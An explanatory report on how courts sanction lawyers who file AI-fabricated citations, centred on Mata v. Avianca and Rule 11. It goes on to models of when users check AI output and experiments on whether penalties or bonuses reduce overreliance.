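# Designing penalties that deter careless delegation to AI systems

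## What careless delegation is and how courts punish it

Careless delegation means giving a task to an AI system and using the result without the checking the task called for. It can happen with any written or analytical work. Most public evidence on how to punish it comes from courts, because judges give written reasons when they impose sanctions (monetary or other penalties), while employers and clients tend to handle such lapses privately. The usual lapse in court is a fabricated citation, a reference to a case or quotation that a chatbot invented and a lawyer or litigant then filed. Verification means checking AI output against an independent source before relying on it, which for a citation starts with looking up the case.

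### Mata v. Avianca

According to *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026), the first US federal case on the subject began when Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had to respond. He had about thirty years' experience, all in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases. He therefore tried ChatGPT, which he had never used before and thought was a "super search engine".

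Judge P. Kevin Castel, in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), set out what Schwartz typed. He first asked the chatbot to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had stopped the limitation clock, and got a general discussion with no cases in it. He then asked for supporting case law, for specific holdings, and finally "show me more cases". ChatGPT obliged with descriptions of decisions that did not exist. Schwartz never had the full text of any of them. He did look for one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it. (His testimony left unclear whether he looked before the first filing or only before the second.)

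Schwartz was not licensed to appear in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had read it for style and grammar but had not opened any of the cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not locate most of the authorities, and named seven. LoDuca passed their reply to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew any part of the brief.

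In April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions. LoDuca got more time by falsely claiming to be on holiday, when it was Schwartz who was going away. On 25 April LoDuca swore an affidavit attaching excerpts, which ChatGPT had also written. The supposed *Varghese* opinion began with a claim over one man's death and switched partway through to another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Schwartz admitted where the cases had come from only on 25 May, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions.

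On 22 June Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them. He also made them write to Mata and to each judge whose name ChatGPT had put on a fake opinion. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had come clean in March or April.

### Carelessness, deception and reasonable reliance

The March brief and the April affidavit were different wrongs. Schwartz testified that when he prepared the brief, it had not occurred to him that the website could invent a case. If that is true, the brief was only careless delegation. By late April both lawyers had ample warning but vouched for the cases anyway, which was deception. Castel based that conclusion on conscious avoidance, the idea that a person who sees a high probability that something is false and deliberately avoids confirming it is as culpable as one who knows. He wrote that sloppy research alone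 would merely have been "objectively unreasonable".

Carelessness and dishonesty are not always easy to separate. Castel also found that LoDuca acted in bad faith when he signed the March brief, because he had made no inquiry of any kind. A lawyer who checks nothing may therefore be treated as dishonest without having told a lie, while one who checks a little and badly is treated as careless. LoDuca had not used the chatbot himself. He trusted a colleague of twenty-five years, who had trusted the chatbot, and each signature made the brief look better checked than it was.

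Careless delegation differs from reasonable reliance on a tested tool. Castel saw "nothing inherently improper" in a lawyer's use of reliable AI. How much checking a task needs depends on how often the tool is wrong and what is at stake. The American Bar Association took roughly this view in Formal Opinion 512 (2024), as quoted by Vaquill (2026), a legal-data vendor. The opinion ties the level of verification to the tool and the task but doesn't specify a numerical level.

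A tool does not count as tested just because it is sold to lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that put the hallucination rate of specialist legal research tools at 17% to 33%. Newer versions probably do better. But in *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), counsel admitted using CoCounsel, a Westlaw product, and Vaquill reports that the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk persists with tools from trusted providers. It seems fair to call a tool tested only when the user has reason to think it errs so rarely on this kind of task that checking its output isn't worth the trouble. This standard covers a pocket calculator but not a research tool that errs one time in six.

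Some citation errors also take more work to catch than others. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free lookup tool that shows whether a cited case exists. Checking whether the case supports the point requires reading it carefully, and checking whether a later court has overturned it requires a citator, a service that tracks how courts have treated each decision. Fabricated citations are therefore the easiest lapse to prove, which is at least part of why they dominate the court record. This makes the record a poor guide to how often people pass on subtler errors.

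### Rule 11, clause by clause

The main instrument in US federal civil cases is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under Rule 11(b), anyone who presents a paper to the court certifies four things to the best of their knowledge, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances. Florida Justice summarizes them in plain language as certifying that the paper has no improper purpose, its legal contentions are warranted, its factual contentions have evidentiary support, and any denials are warranted on the evidence. The duty binds both lawyers and self-represented litigants.

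Fabricated citations breach the second certification, Rule 11(b)(2), which requires legal contentions to rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Castel reasoned that a fake opinion is not existing law. Since 1993 the rule has also covered "later advocating" a filed paper, so a lawyer who learns that a citation is false and does not withdraw it commits a further breach.

None of the four certifications specifically mentions citations, and some judges see a gap. In 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's rule so that the signer represents that cited authorities "exist and are accurately cited". *Rules Suggestion* (Barksdale, 2026), a federal judge's email to the national rules committee, proposed a similar change to Rule 11. According to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Urges Nationwide Rule to Curb Fake AI-generated Case Citations*, the committee was to take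 it up in October 2026. Judges have sanctioned fabricated citations under the existing wording since *Mata*, so such an amendment would make the duty clearer without adding much to it.

Rule 11(c)(1) allows the court to sanction any lawyer, firm or party that broke the rule or is responsible for the breach. A firm must share responsibility for breaches by its partners, associates and employees unless the circumstances are exceptional. Castel could therefore sanction both the firm and Schwartz, who had neither signed the March brief nor entered an appearance in the case.

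Proceedings can start in two ways. Under (c)(2), the opponent serves a motion for sanctions on the other side and waits 21 days before filing it. During this safe harbour, the filer can avoid the motion by withdrawing or correcting the paper. Under (c)(3), the judge starts the matter with a show-cause order, which requires the filer to explain why the conduct described did not breach the rule. Because this route has no safe harbour, the Second Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind Castel, requires subjective bad faith when the judge starts the matter. On an opponent's motion, an objectively unreasonable filing is enough. Courts and commentators dispute whether bad faith should be necessary at all. The bad-faith requirement explains why so much of the *Mata* opinion concerns what each lawyer knew and when.

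Rule 11(c)(4) limits a sanction to what suffices to deter the offender from repeating the conduct and others in a similar position from imitating it. Within that limit, the court may issue non-monetary orders, such as compulsory training, or impose a penalty payable into court. It may also order the offender to pay the legal costs that the breach directly caused the other side (a fee award), but only on a motion and only if effective deterrence warrants it.

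Rule 11(c)(5) limits monetary sanctions in two ways. A court may not impose one on a client who has a lawyer for that lawyer's unfounded legal arguments. It also may not impose one on its own initiative if the parties settled, or the claimant dropped the case, before the court issued its show-cause order. Under (c)(6), the judge must describe the sanctioned conduct and explain the basis for the sanction. Rule 11 does not apply to discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, which has its own sanctions under Rule 37.

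These clauses make it hard for opposing counsel to recover the cost of checking the other side's cases. Opposing counsel has good reason to check them, and in *Mata* it was Avianca's lawyers who alerted the court. To recover the cost of that work under Rule 11, they would have had to make their own motion, and Schwartz and LoDuca could then have avoided paying by withdrawing the brief within three weeks. When the judge starts the process instead, any Rule 11 monetary penalty goes to the court. Avianca's lawyers asked for no fees and received none.

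### Other sanctions, and where the money goes

A federal court also has inherent power to protect its own proceedings, which doesn't depend on any rule. Under the leading case, *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991), a court may award legal fees against a party who wilfully disobeys an order or acts in bad faith (New York City Bar Association, 2023). The 21-day escape doesn't apply here, but someone must prove the bad faith. Castel named inherent power as an alternative basis for his order. He declined to use section 1927, a statute covering lawyers who unreasonably and vexatiously multiply proceedings, because the fake cases had not caused delay.

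Payments to opponents can be much larger than the *Mata* penalty. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, a New York federal judge who had already imposed case-ending sanctions ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his AI use. The order came after he gave them the "runaround" over payment. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute covered in Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*, the judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and made him liable for up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

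Bar discipline is separate from these penalties. The body that licenses lawyers can reprimand, suspend or disbar them, and it often acts after a judge refers the case. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida appeals court fined a lawyer and referred him to the bar over filings with at least 46 hallucinations. In *People v. Crabill* (2023), which Vaquill describes, Colorado's disciplinary judge suspended a lawyer for a year and a day, with 90 days to serve and the rest stayed on probation. He had noticed the problem before his hearing, kept it from the court and blamed an intern. Three months without practice may well cost a lawyer more than any fine in this section. Discipline compensates nobody, though the regulator may recover its expenses. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026)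 reports that an Ontario lawyer owed the Law Society of Ontario $31,150, which one expert considers the highest figure from any Canadian court or tribunal.

Finally, a client can sue for malpractice, or professional negligence. The client generally has to show that the lapse harmed him, for instance that he would have won with a competent brief. If Mata's claim was already too late, as Avianca argued, he could prove little harm from the fake cases. Careless lawyers therefore risk malpractice liability mainly when the client had a strong case.

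| Instrument | Who starts it | Who pays | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 11 motion | The opponent, after 21 days' notice | Lawyer, firm or self-represented litigant | The court, or the opponent through a fee award |
| Rule 11 show-cause order | The judge | Lawyer, firm or self-represented litigant | The court |
| Inherent power | The judge or the opponent | Lawyer, firm or party | The court or the opponent |
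| Section 1927 | The judge or the opponent | The lawyer personally | Usually the opponent |
| Bar discipline | The regulator, often on a judge's referral | The lawyer | The regulator, for its costs |
| Malpractice claim | The client | The lawyer, or an insurer | The client |

### How many cases there are

The standard count is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, began in April 2025. On 10 October 2026 it held 2,184 cases, of which 1,492 were American. By 23 November it held 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), although the number of new cases per quarter fell during the year. Most entries involve self-represented litigants. Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800 worldwide.

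Each entry in Charlotin's database is a decision in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on AI-hallucinated material, and discussed this more than in passing. Charlotin leaves out mere accusations, but uses his judgement to include some decisions where AI use was alleged and not confirmed. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and covers the United States best because its court records are easier to get.

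The total is not a count of sanctions, though journalists and managers sometimes read it as one. Vaquill downloaded the data in October and counted 587 American entries involving lawyers. Only 158 of them, about 27%, listed a dollar amount above $1, and 116 were flagged for a professional sanction. The median amount was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, with penalties and fee awards mixed together. Many of the entries for the last days of May 2026 record only a warning. Others from those days record heavier consequences. An Ohio appeals court charged a self-represented litigant $100, and a federal court in Alabama disqualified a lawyer for six months and referred the matter to the bar. A divorce lawyer in Tulsa was ordered to pay $22,749 and to audit the firm's knowledge base.

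The database omits fabricated citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but did not mention. It also omits the contracts, advice letters and consultants' reports that never come before a court. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered", and relative to the volume of litigation he may be right. But nobody knows how many filings people now draft with AI, or what share of the bad ones go undetected. The data are good evidence of what happens to people who get caught, but they provide very little evidence of how likely people are to get caught. A penalty's deterrent effect depends on that likelihood as much as on the penalty's size.

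### Specific and general deterrence

Specific deterrence discourages the sanctioned person from repeating the conduct, while general deterrence discourages others from doing the same. Rule 11(c)(4) allows for both. In *Mata*, specific deterrence hardly required a financial penalty. Judge Castel believed the lawyers' remorse and thought they were unlikely to reoffend, given the heavy publicity and their clean records. The $5,000 penalty was mostly meant to deter other lawyers. He judged it sufficient and no more than necessary, without estimating how burdensome checking citations is for a busy lawyer or how often fake ones are discovered.

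Rodriguez writes that *Mata* was supposed to be a cautionary tale. Hundreds of lawyers have since filed fabricated citations, but this doesn't prove that the warning failed, because no database counts the lawyers who read about the case and started checking. Judges and regulators setting penalties, and employers writing policies, need to know which penalty would get someone to check a draft that looks fine and that nobody else has read. They can't learn this from the *Mata* opinion or the number of later cases.

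## Why a rational user skips the check

Whether someone checks an AI draft depends partly on what the check costs and what skipping it is likely to cost. Let q be the chance that the unchecked draft contains a serious error, p the probability of detection, S the sanction and c the cost of checking. Someone who skips the check expects to lose q · p · S. A user who weighs nothing else therefore checks when

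q · p · S > c

and the break-even sanction is c / (q · p).

Suppose, for illustration, that checking a brief takes a lawyer two hours at $300 an hour (c = $600). The tool makes a serious error in one brief in five (q = 0.2), and courts catch and penalise one bad brief in twenty (p = 0.05). The break-even sanction is then $60,000. If a better tool cuts q to 0.02, the break-even sanction rises to $600,000.

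| Chance of a serious error (q) | Probability of detection (p) | Cost of checking (c) | Break-even sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | $600 | $60,000 |
| 2% | 5% | $600 | $600,000 |
| 20% | 50% | $600 | $6,000 |
| 20% | 5% | $60 | $6,000 |

Vaquill found a median sanction of $3,000 for American lawyers. With the inputs in the first row, a sanction of that size makes skipping the check cost $30 on average, the value of six minutes of the lawyer's time.

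The condition ignores lawyers' other reasons to check. Many check because they think it is their job or because they fear losing the case or the client, so a sanction only has to add whatever incentive they still lack. The condition also assumes that a check finds every error. If it finds only half, the break-even sanction doubles.

Better AI makes skipping the check harder to deter, but it also makes the check less valuable. Lawyers spend $3,000 on checking for every error they remove when q is 0.2, and $30,000 when q is 0.02. If a fabricated citation costs the court and the other side $10,000 to deal with, the check is worth making when q is 0.2 but not when it is 0.02. Getting lawyers to check in the latter case would take a $600,000 penalty, but that doesn't make $600,000 the right penalty to set.

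### The first few minutes of checking

A user can also check a draft briefly. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search. If the draft contains an error, the chance of having found it after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find one. Each extra minute adds less to that chance than the one before. The user starts checking once the error rate exceeds κ / (D − R), where D is the time lost to an error that gets through and R is the time needed to repair one caught by checking. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and D is 600, so the threshold is about 0.85%.

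Lijo's D covers the whole cost of the error, whoever bears it. A self-interested lawyer counts only the expected penalty for a bad brief, p · S, which is the chance of detection times the sanction. At $300 an hour, 600 minutes are worth $3,000, the same as the expected penalty from a $60,000 sanction with a 5% chance of detection. Facing that penalty, the lawyer would spend at least a little time checking any tool that errs more than about once in 120 drafts. With a $3,000 sanction, p · S falls to $150 and the threshold rises to 25%, so the lawyer wouldn't spend even a minute checking a tool that is wrong one time in five.

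When a tool's error rate is above the threshold, workers check longer the worse the tool is. In Lijo's model, the extra checking exactly offsets the extra errors, so errors get through at the threshold rate. A more accurate tool saves time but doesn't reduce the rate of errors that get through, until it is so accurate that the worker stops checking. The exact offset depends on the shape of the search curve, and it fails under the alternatives that Lijo tried. If it is roughly right, though, the number of bad citations that reach a court depends more on detection, penalties and the ease of checking than on which chatbot lawyers use.

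Some tasks are much easier to check than others. According to *The Checking Problem* (2026), which concerns AI in regulated firms, a tool pays for itself even if all its output is reviewed when checking the work costs much less than producing it, as in extracting set fields from documents. With full review, it does not pay for itself in judgement-heavy work, where checking costs nearly as much as deciding. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the cost of producing work with AI will fall faster than the cost of verifying it, and that this will push people towards using the work unverified.

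The break-even sanction also varies between the steps of checking a single brief. If looking up every cited case takes ten minutes ($50), the break-even sanction for that step is $5,000 with the same q and p. Reading the cases takes most of the two hours, so a lawyer who fears only the penalty for fabricated cases may well do the lookup and skip the reading.

### Working by hand, unchecked AI and checked AI

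Users can also do the work themselves. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses two numbers between 0 and 1. One is d, the probability of giving the task to the AI. The other is s, the effort spent checking its output. Write h for the chance that the worker alone gets the task right and a for the chance that the AI does, so that a = 1 − q. Checking with effort s catches a share φ(s) of the AI's errors, and the worker then redoes the task by hand. The chance of success is

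(1 − d) · h + d · [a + (1 − a) · φ(s) · h]

The worker can succeed by doing the task, by handing it to an AI that gets it right, or by catching the AI's error and redoing the task correctly. If W is the cost of doing the task by hand and V(s) the cost of checking, the total cost is

(1 − d) · W + d · [V(s) + (1 − a) · φ(s) · W]

This leaves out the AI's running cost, which Huang and colleagues usually set to zero. The worker gains b from success, loses L from failure, and chooses d and s to get the best result after costs. A penalty raises L by the expected sanction on a failure, p · S.

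To find where checking begins, suppose the worker has already delegated the task. Only two terms then depend on s, and together they give the net benefit of checking:

(1 − a) · [(b + L) · h − W] · φ(s) − V(s)

Catching an error gives the worker another attempt, which succeeds with probability h, is worth b + L and costs W. The first moment of checking is worthwhile if this expression rises as s leaves zero, that is, if

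(1 − a) · [(b + L) · h − W] · φ′(0) > V′(0)

Here φ′(0) is the rate at which the first bit of effort catches errors, and V′(0) is what that effort costs. The inequality reduces to the simple condition, q · p · S > c, if the check always finds the error, correcting it is free and certain, and the sanction is the only thing at stake.

Huang and colleagues find that the worker is always in one of three regimes: manual work, unchecked delegation or checked delegation. The net gain from delegating without checking is W − (b + L) · (h − a), the labour saved minus the value of any accuracy lost. If this gain is positive and the first moment of checking is not worthwhile, the worker delegates without checking. If checking is worthwhile, and delegating with the best amount of checking is better than working manually, the worker delegates and checks. Otherwise the worker does the task manually.

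People switch abruptly between hand work and delegation because the payoff is linear in d. If delegating a little beats delegating nothing, delegating everything is better still, so a slightly better tool or a slightly busier week can move someone from writing every brief to writing none. The move from unchecked to checked delegation is gradual when the first minutes of checking are productive, but effort jumps when those minutes achieve little, perhaps because the lawyer has to find a password and log in to a database.

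Huang and colleagues also fitted the model to data on one clinician who read 38 patient cases with and without AI. The clinician alone got 44.7% of cases completely right, the AI 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI 39.5%, in about two-thirds of the usual time. On these figures, checking caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. They present this to illustrate how to fit the model, and it does not test whether people behave as the model predicts.

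### How a heavier penalty changes the choice

A heavier penalty for mistakes makes accuracy more valuable, so its effect on AI use depends on whether the worker or the AI is more accurate. Each unit added to the penalty L changes the gain from unchecked delegation by a − h, where a is the AI's accuracy and h is the worker's. If the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%, the penalty discourages unchecked use. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the same penalty encourages it, because the worker can reduce the chance of a mistake by handing the task over.

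Suppose a worker faces Huang and colleagues' illustrative numbers (h = 0.75, a = 0.65, b = 8, L = 6). Doing the task by hand takes this worker 2.5 units of effort, while the most thorough check takes 1 unit and catches only 23% of the AI's errors. At the starting loss of 6, the worker delegates without checking. As the penalty raises the loss, the worker starts checking at about 8, checks as thoroughly as possible at about 17, and goes back to working by hand at about 25. If the AI is right 85% of the time instead of 65%, the same worker starts checking only at about 25 and never goes back to working by hand.

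In this model, the loss follows any failure, whether the worker used AI or did the task by hand. Court sanctions for fabricated citations punish only one kind of error. Lawyers working by hand misread cases but very rarely invent them, so h is close to 1 for this error. The sanctions are therefore likely to discourage unchecked AI use even when the AI's brief would have been better in every other respect.

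Limits on time weaken these effects. Huang and colleagues also model a worker with a fixed budget of time or attention. With a budget of 0.6 units, the worker above cannot do the whole task by hand or reach full checking effort, whatever the penalty. Some workers who would otherwise do the task themselves use AI without checking it because they have time for nothing else.

### Why better AI weakens the incentive

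As q falls, a user who checks is less likely to find an error. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who study operations at the school, find that motivating people to oversee an AI system becomes more costly as the system becomes more reliable. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

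Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. They consider an employer who sees whether the finished work is correct but not how hard anyone checked it. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of checking grows at least in proportion to 1/q. Under any rule that pays only for accuracy, linear or not, the required payment grows without limit as q approaches zero.

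Yin and colleagues' theorems cover only payments that are never negative, so they apply to bonuses but not to fines. Suppose a firm spot-checks one brief in twenty and pays a bonus if the brief is clean. If q is 0.2 and checking a brief costs the lawyer $600, the bonus has to be $60,000, which costs the firm an average of $3,000 per brief. If q falls to 0.02, the average cost rises to $30,000 per brief. A fine of the same size gives the same incentive, but a lawyer who checks properly never pays it. Fines therefore remain more practical than bonuses as AI improves, although a $600,000 fine does little to deter someone who could never pay it. Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant errors in the AI's output and pay workers for catching them, so that the reward for checking depends on how many errors the employer plants rather than how many the AI makes.

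Better AI can also lower the quality of the finished work. In Huang and colleagues' example, when the AI's accuracy rises by five percentage points, some workers who are efficient but poor at checking stop doing the task themselves. They save labour, but their employer gets worse results, because the AI is still less accurate than they were.

The prospect of losing customers can deter carelessness as a fine does. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models AI agents that resell answers from large models and can pay to verify them first. A customer who receives a hallucinated answer leaves for good. Sellers who expect no future dealings don't verify at all, but those who value future dealings enough do, and they put in more effort when more of their customers need accuracy. In effect, the sanction is the value of the lost customer, and the probability of detection is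 100% because every customer notices every bad answer. Few clients of law firms, by contrast, could tell that a case in their own brief doesn't exist.

### Users who misjudge the tool

The analysis so far assumes that the user knows q. In practice, people act on their estimate of q. If a lawyer puts the chance of a serious error at one in ten thousand, the break-even sanction in the illustrative example is $120 million. Someone who thinks the tool never errs expects no penalty, however large S is. If Schwartz's testimony in *Mata* was true, he was in that position, and a $500,000 penalty would have deterred him no more than a $5,000 one.

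Smaller misjudgements of a tool's reliability also matter. In Lijo's model, a worker who thinks the tool errs ten times less often than it does finishes each task about 12 minutes sooner, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra errors. A worker who overestimates the error rate by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, find a similar pattern across whole projects. People who overrate an AI system can reduce their own effort so much that, over some range, a more capable system produces worse joint results. When people underrate the system, results still improve as it does, but more slowly.

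Lijo tested how beliefs about the error rate affect AI reviewers, which could check nine figures in each AI-drafted brief against company filings. A reviewer told the true error rate checked nearly everything or nearly nothing, and switched close to the point where checking became worthwhile. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The experiment used a single model and stated the costs in its prompt, so it is weak evidence of how a tired lawyer would behave.

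Most lawyers could not estimate q well. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a lawyer who has to decide which parts of an AI draft to check but has no evidence of where her tool tends to fail on that kind of task. Lijo calculates that she would need about 352 audited drafts without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.85%. The developer might well change the model before she finished auditing them.

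Users learn little about a tool's reliability from ordinary experience, because people who don't check rarely find out that they were wrong. In the illustrative example, only one unchecked brief in a hundred leads to a sanction. A lawyer who never checks would file a hundred briefs, on average, before the first penalty, and might reasonably take the lack of penalties as proof that the tool works.

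Sanctions can still change behaviour by correcting beliefs. If reading about *Mata* raises a lawyer's estimate of q from one in ten thousand to one in five, the break-even sanction falls from $120 million to $60,000. News coverage changes the estimate, and the size of the fine matters mainly because large fines get more coverage. In a survey of 380 Indian law students, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. Experience may have taught them to check, but students who check more will also find more fabrications, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

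### What lawyers said when caught

In September 2025, 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* collected explanations that lawyers had given to courts. The lawyers were making excuses to the judges who would decide their punishment. Claiming ignorance is safer than admitting to knowingly taking a risk, especially where the sanction depends on bad faith, and a lawyer is unlikely to tell a judge that checking wasn't worth the money. The explanations are therefore better evidence of what kinds of reasons lawyers have than of how common each one is.

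A California lawyer whom an appeals court fined $10,000 said he had not checked his quotations by hand because he hadn't known that AI invents sources. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that lawyers in the early cases repeatedly said the same, or said they had mistaken the chatbot for a legal database like Westlaw. Pfefferkorn reviewed 114 American cases in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* and also found that many lawyers had not understood that the tools could be wrong.

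Others knew they had to check but misjudged a particular tool. A Louisiana lawyer said she had verified her citations with Westlaw Precision without realising it used AI. A lawyer in Washington, DC, had never had a problem with the Lexis AI tool and ignored its warning to double-check. For all these people, accurate information about the tools would do more than a heavier fine. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, says in Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Caught Misusing AI Fuel Emerging Legal Education Sector* that lawyers want more guidance than they have been getting.

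Ignorance is becoming a less believable excuse. In April 2026, Carla Wale, director of the University of Washington's law library, told Michigan Public she was surprised that people were still doing this after so much news coverage (*Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, 2026). As more lawyers learn that AI tools invent cases, a larger share of the remaining lapses should come from people a penalty could in principle deter.

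Time pressure raises the cost of checking. An Indiana lawyer blamed a three-day deadline. A Michigan firm said it normally verified everything but had lost its internet connection shortly before a midnight deadline, with some 1,500 pages of exhibits to assemble. If the two hours of checking in the example were worth $3,000 to the firm instead of $600, the break-even sanction would rise from $60,000 to $300,000. A court could get the same check at less expense by granting an extra day. Pfefferkorn found that 90% of the firms in her sample were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers, and she points to heavy caseloads and limited support. She does not compare this with small firms' share of all court filings, so the figure doesn't show that their lawyers are more careless.

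404 Media found that lawyers most often blamed their assistants. A Florida lawyer working unpaid on an appeal hired a freelance paralegal to help draft the brief and filed it without checking the authorities. An Arizona lawyer relied on a brief writer described as "experienced and credentialed". A Hawaii lawyer paid another lawyer by the day to write a brief and didn't know whether that lawyer had used AI. In these cases, a signer who trusts the drafter will think q is low, even after reading many news stories about chatbots. Warning signers that AI invents cases won't help much if they don't know AI was involved.

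The Hawaii lawyer's sanction was only $100, but a local news story about it spread through the district, and an opposing lawyer brought it up in court. The sanctioned lawyer told 404 Media that "it doesn't help with business" and that other lawyers' sanctions had gone unnoticed because nobody knew where to look. For a lawyer who depends on local reputation, publicity may be the larger part of S, and it seems to depend heavily on luck.

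After learning that his law clerk had used AI without his knowledge, a Texas lawyer banned it in his office. He also began requiring staff to give him a printout of every case they cite, with the relevant passage marked. The ban is hard to enforce, but the printouts make checking much less work because he no longer has to find each case. Staff also can't easily print a case that doesn't exist.

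## Do penalties make people check AI output? Laboratory evidence

If the rational model of checking is right, people should rely less on AI output as mistakes become more expensive. Researchers have tested this by giving people AI advice and paying them for right answers, sometimes also charging them for wrong ones. These incentives usually reduced overreliance, which means following AI output when one's own judgement or a check would have done better. They never came close to eliminating it, and in one study they made no measurable difference.

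### Charging for wrong answers

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran the experiments that come closest to testing a fine, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Across five studies, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI model, which the researchers had picked because it got almost all of the questions wrong.

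In the first two studies, no money depended on the answers. People without AI declined 36% of the questions in one study and 44% in the other, compared with 6% and 3% for people with AI.

In the other three studies, half the participants gained $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Under this rule, participants could expect to gain from answering only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. In Study 3, which had 843 participants, a reminder of the rule appeared with every question. The table shows the results of Study 3; the share of wrong answers was calculated from the other two shares.

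| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Right | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Wrong | 40% | 32% | 87% | 76% |
| Requests for AI advice, out of six | – | – | 5.27 | 4.53 |

The stakes cut requests for AI advice by about 14% and raised the share of right answers by about half. But people with stakes and AI still did much worse than people with no AI. On these averages, they lost about 36 cents over the six questions and would have done better to decline every question. People with stakes and no AI lost about 3 cents.

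Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI would weaken the effect of stakes on how willing people were to say "I don't know", but found no sign of this in any of the three studies. In Study 2 (812 people), which mentioned the payment rule only once, stakes had no significant effect on declining to answer, although people with stakes again asked for less advice and got more answers right. In Study 4 (853 people), the AI's answer appeared whether or not people asked for it. Among those who saw it, stakes still doubled the share of right answers, from 7% to 14%.

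Confidence ratings from Study 2 may also explain why the penalty did so little. Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without stakes, the average was about 30 for people without AI and 76 for people with it. Stakes lowered the average for people with AI only to about 74. If those ratings roughly match how likely people thought they were to be right, most people with AI expected to make money by answering. Larger stakes of the same kind would then have made answering look more attractive. This is the same problem as with the lawyer who thinks a chatbot never errs.

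### Paying people to work without the AI

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tried a reward for independent work. They begin with a person who can either accept the AI's answer or solve the task alone. In the previous section's symbols (a and h for the AI's and the person's chances of being right, b and L for the gain and the loss, W for the cost of doing the work), accepting is worth

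a · b − (1 − a) · L

and solving is worth

h · b − (1 − h) · L − W

The first is at least as large as the second when

a ≥ h − W / (b + L)

Someone who weighs only these costs will therefore accept answers from an AI that they know to be less accurate than they are. Suppose that solving a task takes $100 of effort, the person is right 90% of the time, and b + L is $1,000. The person accepts the answer of any AI that is right at least 80% of the time. If a heavier penalty raises b + L to $10,000, the threshold rises to 89%. Penalties narrow the gap but close it completely only if the work costs nothing. (Huang and colleagues' model draws the same line between manual work and unchecked delegation.)

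A bonus can close the gap. If the person receives θ for solving a task alone and getting it right, the condition becomes

a ≥ h + (θ · h − W) / (b + L)

The last term is zero when θ = W / h, which is about $111 in the example. The person then accepts the AI's answer only when the AI is at least as accurate as they are.

Holstein and colleagues tested this on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. Each photograph came with an AI's suggestion and a confidence level. One group earned 6p for every right answer. A second earned 3p for every right answer, plus a fixed bonus of 3p if they had chosen to solve the photograph themselves. A third earned 3p plus a targeted bonus of 6p, available only when the AI's confidence was low. Everyone could earn up to £1.80 on top of a £1 fee.

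| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer, all photographs | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accepted it where people outperform the AI | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Right, all photographs | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right where people outperform the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

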